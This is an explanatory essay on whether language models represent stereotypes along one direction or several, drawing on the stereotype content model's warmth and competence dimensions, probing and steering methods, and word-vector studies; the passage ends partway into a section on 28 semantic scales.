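# Is stereotyping in language models one direction or a structured multidimensional space?

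## What the question asks and how models represent concepts

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It learns grammar and facts from that text, but also what people write about one another, including stereotypes. A stereotype is a characteristic, positive or negative, that people associate with a social group and attribute to its members. Researchers usually study stereotypes in language models by examining what the models write. Some now also examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and try to work out how it organizes these associations.

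The sentences "older people are kind but forgetful" and "the rich are clever but cold" both state stereotypes, but the first portrays a group as warm and not very able, while the second portrays a group as able and not warm. A model might place both sentences on one scale from unprejudiced to prejudiced. It might instead have separate scales for age and wealth. Or it might place every group on scales for warmth and competence, the two dimensions that social psychologists would expect.

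The answer affects how engineers use two techniques. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal numbers while it runs, to change its output. Erasure removes one or more directions from those numbers so that a simple classifier can no longer detect a concept in them. Both techniques require an engineer to decide how many directions to change. With the wrong number, some stereotypes remain or the model changes in unintended ways.

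### Activations, directions and subspaces

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In a model with eight billion parameters, this list typically has about 4,000 entries, so an activation is a point in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model's work to adjusting sliders, in which each direction in the space is a slider for some feature of the text and each activation has a position on thousands of sliders at once.

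A direction, or axis, is a vector of length 1. A text's position on it is the projection of the text's activation onto that vector, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose an activation has only two entries, the first tracking warmth and the second competence, and the sentence about older people has the activation (3, −2) and the sentence about the rich (−2, 3). On the warmth direction, (1, 0), their positions are 3 and −2. On the competence direction, (0, 1), they are −2 and 3. A third direction, for overall goodness, which psychologists call valence, runs along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Both sentences have the same position on it, 3 × 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = 0.71. A researcher who measured only valence would conclude that the model treats the two stereotypes alike.

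Cosine similarity shows how wrong that would be. It divides the same sum of products by the lengths of both vectors, and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). For the two sentences it is −12/13, or about −0.92, so their vectors point in almost opposite directions.

In a model with a 4,096-dimensional representation space, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so they are nearly at right angles. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this observation weakened earlier claims that models keep separate concepts on separate axes by design. A cosine of 0.01 between a "gender bias" and a "race bias" direction is therefore weak evidence of anything, while a cosine of 0.3 would be quite informative.

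A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. The toy example has three named directions but rank 2, because valence is an equal mix of warmth and competence. Dozens of axes are easy to name, but the number of named axes does not determine the rank.

All of this assumes that concepts are directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known example, from older word vectors, "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that claims that a concept is a direction can be tested only if they specify the model, layer, concept and texts. So a stereotype direction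 found at layer 16 of one model with one set of sentences is evidence only about that model, layer and set of sentences.

### How researchers find a direction

The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to average the model's activations over texts with the concept and over texts without it, then subtract one average from the other. This difference of means, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, does not account for how widely the activations scatter within each set of texts.

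A probe is a simple, usually linear model trained to predict a property from activations. Its weights form a direction that takes the scatter into account. When both sets scatter in the same bell-shaped pattern, the best linear probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the scatter and Δμ is the difference of means. Suppose the two sets differ by 1 on each of two independent entries, but the variance within each set is 9 on the first entry and 1 on the second. The difference of means points along (1, 1), while the probe points along (1/9, 1) because the noisier first entry is less useful for telling the sets apart. The cosine between the two directions is 0.78.

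Gaps of about that size sometimes occur in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine between the two kinds of direction of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two sets of activations overlapped more.

How a direction is computed also affects what it is good for. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions between a covariance-adjusted probe and the difference of means. They compared how well these directions steered truthfulness and sentiment in three models when the side effects on unrelated text were equal. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detecting the concept, and this pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of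 layer, model and concept. They did not test stereotypes, but the same probably applies, so a stereotype probe's high accuracy does not show that it would steer well.

A probe can also succeed on information that the model hardly uses. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared the arrangement of demographic groups inside Mistral-7B with how those groups answered American opinion surveys. The two matched fairly well at some places in the model, with correlations up to 0.63. But swapping the entire demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, studied stereotypes specifically and found that probes did best in the middle layers of three models, while the estimated influence on the output peaked at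 the last layer. The distance between the peaks was 36 to 53% of the model's depth.

Both recipes are designed to return one direction. To find out how many there are, researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next, and so on, with the share of variance that each explains. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) applied PCA to 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, which they built from pairs of antonyms. They projected 301 words onto all 28, using the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. The first three components explained between 40 and 55% of the variance. If the axes had been unrelated, each component would have explained 3.6%, so three would have explained about 11%.

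That is a real compression, but it leaves about half of the variance outside the first three components. PCA is also limited to variation that the chosen texts contain, so a set of sentences about gender will never produce an axis for religion. It ranks directions by variance, which may not match their effect on the output. Its components also have no built-in sign, so *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, has to check afterwards which end of the axis is positive.

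### Three things called "the bias direction"

Papers use the phrase "the bias direction", or something close to it, for at least three different objects.

One is a category axis, which separates groups within a single social category, such as women from men. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses two such axes, a feminine–masculine vector and a Black–white vector. The race vector comes from sentences in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, so it may well carry dialect as much as race. A model often needs to tell groups apart. The pronoun "he" is correct after "The king laughed because", but a strong lean towards "he" after "The salesperson laughed because" is a stereotype. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) measured both influences on Llama 2 7B's pronoun predictions and got a weight of 0.31 for factual gender and 0.23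 for stereotyped gender. When they edited the model to remove the stereotyped part, that weight fell to 0.12, but the factual one also fell, to 0.17, so the two signals partly overlap.

Another is a content axis, which tracks what a text says about a group, such as how warm or cold the group is, regardless of which group it is. The kind–cruel axis of Kozlowski and colleagues is an example. In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue used probes for warmth and competence to look for such axes inside models, across 98 groups ranging from doctors to criminals.

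The last runs from stereotyped text to neutral text. Dubey (2025), in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, wrote 70 sentences of each kind, covering gender, race, age, religion, disability and class, and trained probes on gpt2-large, a small older model. At layer 16 the probe separated the two kinds perfectly. But the stereotyped sentences include "Women are too emotional to be CEOs", which is a sweeping insult to a group, while the neutral ones include "The engineer solved the problem efficiently", which reports an event. A probe could tell these apart by the insult, the generalisation or the mere mention of a group, and we can't tell from the perfect score which it used.

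Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found a related problem using a tighter contrast. They used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with a stereotyped answer, a non-stereotyped answer and an "unknown" option, and took the difference of means between the first two as the contrast direction. Its cosine with the direction that most changes the model's preference between those two answers was −0.016, about what two random directions would give. Removing the contrast direction from the activations lowered the usual bias score, but often because the model stopped answering. On 1,500 questions where the context settled the answer, 20.8% of responses flipped to "unknown". This depends on the model, since in Llama-3.2-3B the answer rate hardly changed and the score for stereotyped preference fell in all six categories tested.

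So a result about one of these objects does not necessarily hold for the others, as the toy example shows. If we give each activation a third entry, which is 4 for any sentence that generalises about a group and 0 otherwise, the two opening stereotypes become (3, −2, 4) and (−2, 3, 4), and a neutral sentence is (0, 0, 0). The difference of means between stereotyped and neutral text is (0.5, 0.5, 4). Both stereotypes have the position 4.06 on that direction and the neutral sentence has 0, so a single axis separates them perfectly. Warmth and competence are still represented on two other axes, but averaging nearly cancelled them because one group was high where the other was low. Conversely, finding two clean content axes would not rule out a general marker for stereotyped text alongside them.

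Even when a paper studies only one kind of bias, the phrase "the bias direction" can mislead, because it may refer to just one of several dimensions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studies bias in language models that grade other models' answers, which is different from stereotyping. It uses "the bias direction" as shorthand for the main axis of a subspace with three to five dimensions, and that axis accounts for 39 to 47% of the variance.

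### The candidate answers

Four answers cover most of what researchers have proposed or assumed.

| Answer | What would favour it | What it would mean for steering and erasure |
|---|---|---|
| One shared axis | A direction fitted on some stereotypes detects and changes stereotypes about other groups, with other content | One vector could correct everything, and erasure could remove a single dimension |
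| One axis per social category | Directions for gender, race or religion work within their own category and fail outside it | Each category needs its own vector, and erasing one leaves the rest intact |
| A few content axes shared by all groups | A warm–cold direction fitted on some groups correctly places groups from categories it has never met, and competence needs a second direction | A handful of vectors would do, but a correction for one group would move others |
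| Many dimensions with no small summary | Variance spreads thinly over many components, and probes keep succeeding after the removal of the first several directions | No short list of vectors is enough, and erasure has to cut deep |

The first and third answers are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. If a model tends to rate groups as good or bad overall, warmth and competence rise and fall together, and a single valence axis captures most of both. A study that uses only insults therefore cannot separate the two answers. Mixed stereotypes are the useful test cases, because the two opening sentences have the same valence but differ on everything else.

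The second and third can both be true. A model has to represent both which group a text is about and what the text says about that group, so category axes and content axes very likely coexist. The dispute is over which of them the model's stereotyped answers depend on. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) relies on content, on the grounds that two dimensions capture the stereotypes of many different groups. A result from Tumurchuluun and colleagues points towards categories. They switched off individual features, which are small components that a separate network extracts from the activations, and none of those they evaluated had the same effect across social categories. This is only moderate evidence against a shared axis, because they had picked the features separately for each category, and a shared direction could be the sum of many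 features that each look specific to one category.

One direction may not be enough to represent even a single category, such as gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender cues in the language model BERT, describes how early work measured a word's bias by its projection onto one gender direction, and how critics later objected that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions.

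The number of dimensions a concept occupies matters differently for erasure and steering. Erasure fails if a probe can still read the concept from any remaining direction, so it has to deal with every readable dimension, whether or not the model uses it. Steering only has to move the dimensions that affect the output, and one vector might do that even in a high-rank space. Its weakness is spillover, which is a change in something it did not target. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to call winter kind. Across all their pairs of axes, these side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes, up to about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering's success also varies a good deal with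 the concept, the prompt and the layer.

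## What social psychology predicts about the structure of stereotypes

Social psychology is the source of both the claim that a few content axes can describe every group and its main competitor, the claim that one axis is enough. For decades, most psychologists followed Gordon Allport, whose 1954 book treated prejudice as antipathy. On that view, people dislike an out-group (a group they do not belong to) and attribute bad traits to it, so stereotypes differ mainly in how negative they are.

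According to the stereotype content model (SCM), two dimensions, warmth and competence, organise the stereotypes of all groups. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, pointed out that Americans stereotype housewives as sweet but incapable and rich people as capable but cold. These stereotypes are nearly opposites, and neither is plain dislike. Stereotypes also have more specific content, such as the notion that Black people are "rhythmic", but in the SCM these are details on top of the two dimensions.

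### Warmth, competence and their causes

The model is based on two things people need to know about strangers. The first is warmth, or whether they mean well, which covers traits such as friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness. The second is competence, or whether they can act on their intentions, which covers traits such as skill, intelligence and confidence.

Each dimension has its own predicted cause. Groups that seem to compete with the rest of society for money or power look cold, because their goals appear to conflict with everyone else's. Groups with high status look competent, because people tend to assume that anyone with a good job and a high income earned them. The second prediction could have failed, since people might instead resent high-status groups and see them as incompetent but lucky.

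High and low values on two dimensions give four combinations, and the model links each one to an emotion. An idealised group represents each combination, with +1 for high and −1 for low. The last column gives ratings from one of the surveys described below, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over a cluster of groups with similar ratings.

| Group | Idealised (warmth, competence) | Predicted emotion | Average ratings of its cluster (warmth, competence) |
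|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | (+1, −1) | Pity | (3.73, 2.28) |
| The rich | (−1, +1) | Envy | (3.23, 4.29) |
| The poor | (−1, −1) | Contempt | (2.42, 1.97) |
| The middle class | (+1, +1) | Admiration | (3.79, 3.78) |

The idealised coordinates exaggerate some groups' positions. For example, the rich share a cluster with professionals, educated people, men, Asians and Jews, and that cluster's average warmth is close to the average for all groups. Rich people on their own scored lower on warmth in a shorter survey, at 2.48.

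Psychologists call the stereotypes of older people and the rich ambivalent because they are high on one dimension and low on the other. The positive half does not cancel the prejudice in the negative half. The SCM predicts that ambivalent stereotypes are common because both halves help to justify the existing order. If older people are seen as kind but forgetful, others can like them and still keep them out of important jobs. If the rich are seen as clever but cold, others can believe they deserve their success and still resent them.

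### The survey evidence

In their first main survey, Fiske and colleagues asked 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts to rate 23 groups on lists of traits, based on how American society views each group rather than on their own beliefs. They averaged the ratings for each group and ran a cluster analysis, which puts groups with similar ratings together. Both samples produced four clusters. Groups in the first were rated competent but not very warm, those in the second warm but not very competent, those in the third low on both, and those in the fourth in the middle. Among the students, 13 of the 23 groups fell into the first two clusters, where the stereotypes are ambivalent.

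No cluster was high on both dimensions, but the survey included almost no groups that the participants belonged to or that American society treats as its standard. A second survey, of 148 students, added such groups, along with more low-status ones. It produced a cluster high on both dimensions, which contained Christians, the middle class, students, White people and women. Nine of the 24 groups fell into the ambivalent clusters, so the share of ambivalent stereotypes depends a lot on which groups are included.

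The middle cluster is harder to interpret. Black people were in it in earlier surveys, which might have meant that Americans had no clear stereotype of them. But when the first main survey asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people, the professionals fell in the competent cluster and the poor in the cluster that was low on both dimensions. The earlier middling rating was probably an average of these two very different stereotypes. A group near the centre of a map can therefore have strong stereotypes that cancel out.

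The surveys also supported the predicted causes, at least for status. Across groups, perceived status correlated with perceived competence at 0.98 among the students in the first survey, and perceived competition correlated with warmth at −0.68. A correlation as high as 0.98 could mean that the two scales measure the same thing. But the second survey dropped a status question about education, which overlapped with the trait "intelligent", and the correlation was still 0.98. The link between competition and warmth was much weaker when the researchers calculated it separately for each participant, averaging −0.22 among students and −0.11 among other adults in the first survey.

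Another 55 students rated how each group made people feel, and the emotions separated the quadrants less neatly than the theory predicts. Pity was highest for the cluster with older people (3.66) and envy for the cluster with the rich (2.58). But the cluster with the rich also received slightly more admiration than the cluster with the middle class, and the poor received more pity (3.39) than contempt (2.50).

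The maps have two dimensions because the researchers built them from two ratings, warmth and competence, and a cluster analysis of two ratings can't reveal a third dimension. When the researchers analysed the 26 questions separately for each group, they typically found five to eight factors, meaning sets of answers that rise and fall together. Some of those questions concerned status and competition, so the number of factors is not a count of trait dimensions. The researchers then kept the traits that behaved consistently across groups. The surveys are good evidence that warmth and competence are different from each other, but weaker evidence that no other dimensions matter.

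### Does the pattern hold outside the United States?

Some of the stereotype content model's findings may reflect American culture. Americans are unusually inclined to believe that people get what they deserve, which could produce the link between status and competence. American norms of political correctness might also lead people to add a compliment to every insult, which would make ambivalent stereotypes look more common than they are. Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues (2009) listed these objections in *Stereotype content model across cultures* and tested the model in ten other countries.

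In seven European countries, 755 participants rated the 15 nations that then belonged to the European Union. Germany and the United Kingdom were rated the most competent and least warm, while Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain were rated the warmest and least competent. Thirteen of the 15 nations had reliably different ratings on the two dimensions, so mixed stereotypes also occur outside the United States. Status again predicted competence in all seven countries. Competition predicted warmth less consistently, with correlations from −0.48 in Belgium to −0.02 in France and no reliable link in three countries.

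In Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, participants rated groups from their own societies. The two dimensions again separated the groups, but no cluster was high on both. Unlike the American middle class, participants' own groups and their society's standard groups were not rated high on both, which Cuddy and colleagues connect with norms of modesty in more collectivist cultures. *Social–Structural Antecedents Come Forward to Elicit Envy to Distant Out-Groups* mentions other differences in post-Soviet countries, which researchers have attributed to those countries' socialist past. The two dimensions seem to hold well across cultures, but the positions of particular groups and the role of competition vary more.

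### One axis or two is partly a matter of degree

In a halo effect, someone who likes a group rates it highly on everything, so ratings of warmth and competence rise and fall together. If stereotypes were purely a halo effect, the correlation r between the two ratings would be 1, and people could not see older people as warm but less competent and the rich as competent but cold.

Real correlations lie between the extremes, and PCA shows how much of the variance a single dimension then captures. If the two ratings are standardised, each has a variance of 1 and the total is 2. Their correlation matrix has 1s on the diagonal and r elsewhere, so its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the principal directions, are 1 + r and 1 − r. The first component therefore explains (1 + |r|)/2 of the variance, which is 50% when r = 0, 75% when r = 0.5 and 95% when r = 0.9. No intermediate value of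 r marks the point where two dimensions become one, so a researcher who reports a "dominant axis" needs to give the percentage.

When r is positive, the first principal component is the sum of the warmth and competence ratings, or valence. When r is negative, it is competence minus warmth, which does not measure valence. In both cases, PCA does not return warmth and competence themselves, even if those are the dimensions people use. When r = 0, every pair of perpendicular axes is an equally valid solution.

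The choice of groups can produce any of these results. With all four idealised groups, r = 0 and each component explains half of the variance. If a study leaves out older people, r rises to 0.5 and a valence axis explains 75% of the variance. If it leaves out the middle class instead, which is roughly the East Asian pattern, r falls to −0.5 and a competence-minus-warmth axis explains 75%. With only the poor and the middle class, valence explains all of the variance.

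The same thing seems to happen in the real surveys. We can roughly estimate r across groups from each cluster's published averages, weighted by the number of groups in the cluster.

| Survey | Estimated r | Share of the first component | What the first component tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 American groups, mostly out-groups (students in the first survey) | −0.07 | 53% | Almost arbitrary |
| 24 American groups, including in-groups and more low-status groups (second survey) | 0.38 | 69% | Valence |
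| 15 European nations | −0.98 | 99% | Competence minus warmth |

These estimates ignore the scatter within clusters, and the European one rests on only three cluster averages, so it is surely too extreme. The two American surveys also used somewhat different traits. Still, the differences between the estimates are large. The second survey excluded drug dealers as an outlier because their warmth was so low, and adding back that one group raises the estimate from 0.38 to about 0.44. The European nations lie close to a single line, but it runs from warm and less able to cold and able, so it would be wrong to call that axis "negative stereotypes".

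Correlations across groups also differ from correlations across the people who rate one group. *War or Peace?*, a study of how people see rival powers, asked American, Chinese and Japanese participants to rate all three nationalities. For each nationality, warmth and competence had a correlation between 0.24 and 0.58, so the first component would explain 62 to 79% of the variance. Participants who found a nationality warmer than others did also tended to find it more competent. Such a halo effect among raters can occur even when warmth and competence are uncorrelated across groups, so a study that reports one axis or two has to specify whether it measured variation across groups or across raters.

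### Rivals that turn or bend the axes

Some older theories also have two dimensions but place the axes differently. In 1968 Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan mapped the traits that people use to describe one another, and interpreted the map with a social axis and an intellectual axis, both running from good to bad. These axes are close to warmth and competence, but they need not be perpendicular. If both partly measure general goodness, the angle between them will be less than 90°.

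Agency and communion, a pair of terms from personality psychology, also overlap with competence and warmth. Communion is nearly the same as warmth, while agency is more about taking action than having ability. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants rated 300 trait words on several such concepts, including masculinity, femininity and individualism. Two factors accounted for almost 90% of the variance in the ratings, which suggests that many of the rival labels describe the same two dimensions. Because the experiment measured how the concepts overlap, it doesn't show that two factors explain 90% of what people believe about groups.

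Charles Osgood's theory from the 1950s is a more serious competitor. Osgood and his colleagues found three dimensions in the meanings of words: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In judgements of people, potency and activity merge, leaving two dimensions. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that these probably lie in the same plane as warmth and competence, rotated by 45°.

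For the idealised groups, evaluation would be (warmth + competence)/√2 and potency would be (competence − warmth)/√2. The middle class and the poor then sit at +1.41 and −1.41 on evaluation and at 0 on potency. The rich and older people sit at 0 on evaluation and at +1.41 and −1.41 on potency. The distances between the four groups are the same on either pair of axes, so they cannot show which pair is right. A variable from outside the map, such as status, can help. In the first American survey, status had a correlation of 0.98 with competence and only 0.04 with warmth. On Osgood's axes, status correlates at roughly 0.7 with both. Competence therefore looks like the more natural axis, at least for status. The evidence is less clear in the second survey, where status also had a correlation of 0.35 with warmth.

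In 2016, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues proposed a plane with different dimensions. They objected that SCM surveys choose warmth and competence in advance, so they asked people how similar groups were without naming any traits. The main dimension was agency, which they tied to socioeconomic success, and the second was beliefs, from progressive to conservative. Groups near the middle of the plane seemed more communal than groups at its edges, but communion did not form its own axis.

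This agency–beliefs–communion model predicts that warmth depends on distance from the centre of the map, not on position along a direction. Suppose that a warm group is at the centre, (0, 0), and two cold groups are on opposite edges, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). No direction in the plane can represent this difference in warmth, because the central group's position on any direction is halfway between the positions of the other two. A linear probe limited to that plane would therefore miss warmth. A larger space could still contain a separate direction for warmth, so finding one would not refute the model's account of similarity.

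### Splitting warmth and competence

Other critics accept the two dimensions but think each combines different things. In 2007 Leach, Ellemers and Barreto argued that warmth mixes sociability (being friendly) with morality (being honest). A charming swindler, for example, is sociable but not moral. The original SCM scales contained both kinds of trait, since "sincere" is a moral trait and "good-natured" a social one. Competence can also split into ability and assertiveness, the part of agency that concerns ambition and confidence.

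Caldera and Mosso (2026), in *Spontaneous stereotypes*, tested the four-way split on stereotypes of southern Italians, with 245 young adults from across Italy. Earlier research had found that southerners were stereotyped as warm but not very competent. Participants rated how their society sees southerners on 12 pairs of opposed traits, three for each facet. On a scale from 1 to 5, sociability averaged 4.45 but morality only 2.72, below the midpoint. Ability averaged 2.16 and assertiveness 2.87. Averaging sociability and morality into a single warmth score would have given about 3.6 and hidden the suggestion that southerners are seen as friendly but dishonest.

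The researchers then compared how well models with two and with four dimensions reproduced the correlations among the ratings. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the four-dimensional model scored 0.977 and the two-dimensional one 0.640. Morality even correlated more strongly with ability (0.44) than with sociability (0.18), which is hard to reconcile with putting morality and sociability on one axis. But these correlations are among people who rated a single group, so they don't show that four dimensions are needed to describe the differences between many groups, which is what the SCM was designed to do.

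The participants also wrote down the words people commonly use for southern Italians, so the researchers did not have to choose the traits for them. About 30% of the 821 words concerned sociability, 25% morality, 23% ability and 13% assertiveness. Only 5% concerned beliefs, the second dimension in Koch and colleagues' map. Beliefs may matter much more in stereotypes of groups such as Christians or feminists than in those of a regional group.

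In 2021 Abele, Ellemers, Fiske, Koch and Yzerbyt, who had defended several of these rival models, published a joint attempt to reconcile them. They treat ability and assertiveness as facets of a "vertical" dimension (getting ahead), and sociability and morality as facets of a "horizontal" one (getting along). As Caldera and Mosso summarise it, these two dimensions can be enough when people judge many groups, but judgements of a single group are more detailed, and the purpose of the judgement also matters. If that is right, a map of dozens of groups should need fewer dimensions than a close study of what people say about one of them, and the two results would be compatible.

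## Evidence from word vectors

The surveys in the previous section measured stereotypes by asking people for ratings. Word vectors let researchers look for the same structure in text. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the words that appear around a given word, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Older systems such as word2vec, GloVe and FastText produce static vectors, one fixed vector per word. A modern language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token, stored in a table called the embedding matrix. Its layers then turn these into contextual vectors, which depend on the rest of the text.

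### Building an axis from antonyms

To build a kind–cruel axis, a researcher takes several pairs of antonyms with roughly that meaning, such as kind–cruel and gentle–brutal. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the negative word's vector from the positive word's vector and divides the result by its length. The axis is the average of these differences:

d = (1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / ‖aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻‖

Here N is the number of pairs, and aⱼ⁺ and aⱼ⁻ are the vectors of the positive and negative words in pair j. A word's score on the axis is the cosine similarity between its vector and d.

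Suppose word vectors have only two entries, "kind" minus "cruel" is (3, 4), and "gentle" minus "brutal" is (4, −3). Dividing each difference by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which average to (0.7, 0.1). The second entries, which might reflect how formal the words are, have opposite signs, so averaging nearly cancels them. If "grandfather" is (4, 3) and "millionaire" is (−3, 4), their cosine similarities with the average are 0.88 and −0.48, which puts "grandfather" on the kind side and "millionaire" on the cruel side.

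Averaging matters because antonyms tend to have similar vectors. People write "kind" and "cruel" in much the same sentences, so the difference between any two antonyms' vectors is small and noisy. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) tries to reduce this problem by building axes from BERT's contextual vectors. Other researchers use whole lists of words instead of pairs, and subtract the average vector of the cold words from the average vector of the warm words (a difference of means).

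When two axes are not perpendicular, projecting a word onto each one separately counts their overlap twice. For example, if the warmth and competence axes have a cosine of 0.5, and a word's projections are 0.6 on warmth and 0.3 on competence, the whole competence score could come from the overlap, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An alternative is to find the weighted sum of the two axes that best approximates the word's vector. That gives a warmth coordinate of (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.6 and a competence coordinate of (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0. These coordinates avoid the double counting, but they don't show how much the axes overlap.

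### Warmth and competence in static vectors

Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, used such coordinates to place words on the plane of warmth and competence. They built the axes from 283 seed words that psychologists had labelled, such as "friendly" and "dishonest" for warmth and "smart" and "lazy" for competence. Then they checked whether 3,159 other labelled words fell on the correct side of the relevant axis. With the best FastText vectors, 85.0% of the warmth words and 85.8% of the competence words did, compared with 72.8% and 74.2% for GloVe vectors trained on Twitter. About 70% of the warmth words in the full list are cold, so labelling every one "cold" would score roughly 70%. For warmth, FastText clearly beat that baseline, but the Twitter vectors barely did.

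The researchers then placed 24 groups on the plane. For each group, they averaged the vectors of the words that crowd workers had written when asked for stereotypes of it, such as "old", "feeble" and "kind" for grandfathers. They didn't use the vectors of the groups' names because those could carry biases of their own. Two-thirds of the groups landed in the quadrant that earlier surveys predicted. Those surveys had put almost half of the groups in the competent-but-cold quadrant, so always guessing that quadrant would have been right for about 45% of the groups.

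Some of the misses came from the words the workers chose. Surveys had found that Americans stereotype Arabs as cold and incompetent, but the method put them on the competent side, probably because workers wrote words like "dangerous", which imply an ability to act. "Gentlemen" came out warmer than "male" because workers described gentlemen as polite and considerate.

The crowd workers had also written an opposite for each stereotype. Of 895 pairs, 21% changed sides on warmth alone and 17% on competence alone, which suggests that people can adjust the two dimensions separately rather than using a single good–bad axis. However, this is evidence about people, as is much of the result for the 24 groups. The vectors contain readable directions for warmth and competence, but the workers supplied the links between groups and traits, such as the link between grandfathers and kindness.

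The angle between the two axes also depends on how researchers build them. A follow-up paper by Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* (2022), used vectors for whole sentences, such as "These people are always friendly". Psychologists had labelled each seed word on only one dimension, so "friendly" had a label for warmth but none for competence. The sentence vectors for warmth and competence were negatively correlated. To bring the axes closer to perpendicular, the researchers wrote sentences with two adjectives, such as "smart and friendly" or "stupid and cruel", fitted axes between opposite corners of the warmth-competence plane, and rotated them by 45° to get warmth and competence. Before the rotation, the axes were in effect Osgood's evaluation and potency.

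This raised the share of two-adjective sentences in the correct quadrant from 73.9% to 81.6% for the best of five sentence models, but lowered it for two of the others. With a further step that reduced the number of dimensions, the best model put 82% of 22 groups in the predicted quadrant, compared with 45% for a method that only counted warm and competent words. So the plane is useful for reading stereotypes in text, but a small cosine between a warmth axis and a competence axis may reflect the word lists as much as the vectors.

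### Scoring groups by their own names

A more direct test scores the names that refer to a group. In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) did this with contextual vectors from twelve language models, ranging from GPT-2 and BERT to Llama-3-8B. They used seven dimensions: sociability and morality (the two parts of warmth), ability and agency (the two parts of competence), status, politics and religion. For each seed word, they had a model write example sentences without names or gendered pronouns. They averaged the word's vectors over those sentences and all layers, then built each axis as a difference of means.

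Most of the models did fairly well on new words. Llama-3-8B put 79% of warmth words and 81% of competence words on the correct side. Within warmth, it got 87% of morality words right but only 66% of sociability words. The religion axis is hard to assess because the test had 142 religious words and only six non-religious ones.

The researchers then scored 100 common American women's names and 100 men's names in neutral sentences such as "This is Mary". Women's names scored higher on warmth in all twelve models, and men's names scored higher on competence in ten. On the finer dimensions, men's names scored reliably higher on ability in nine models, on agency in seven and on status in six. Ordinary gendered words, such as "aunt" and "uncle", mostly differed in the same direction, but with only nine words per gender, many of the differences were not statistically significant.

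This is a mixed stereotype, so a single valence axis cannot explain it. But the result fits a category axis as well as content axes. Two groups always differ by a single vector, and a feminine–masculine direction that leans towards warmth and away from competence would produce the same scores. Researchers need many groups from several categories to tell these explanations apart. The seven scores also do not imply seven independent dimensions, since some of the axes may largely coincide.

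Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, studied race, gender and class together and found that stereotypes were closer to a single axis. They used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and sorted trait adjectives by whether they were closer to words for men or women, White or Black people, and the rich or the poor. The traits closest to advantaged groups, especially the rich, tended to be positive, warm, competent and dominant at once. This looks like a halo effect, and it conflicts with the surveys in which Americans described the rich as competent but cold.

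Two problems weaken this result. A static vector merges all the senses of a word, so some of the warmth associated with "rich" may come from its use to describe soil and flavours. The traits were also unevenly distributed, with 59% assigned to White men and 5% to Black women, so the profiles of some groups rest on few words. Still, the vectors of group names do not always reproduce the pattern the stereotype content model predicts.

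### Twenty-eight scales in the embedding matrix

Kozlowski and colleagues compared the embedding matrices of modern language models with human ratings of words on the 28 scales mentioned earlier, such as kind–cruel, rather than starting with warmth and competence. The ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the American population, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The survey covered 360 words, but the comparison used only the 301 that were single tokens in the models. The researchers built each axis from ten antonym pairs. They report most results for three sizes of Gemma 3. Results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters were similar but somewhat weaker.

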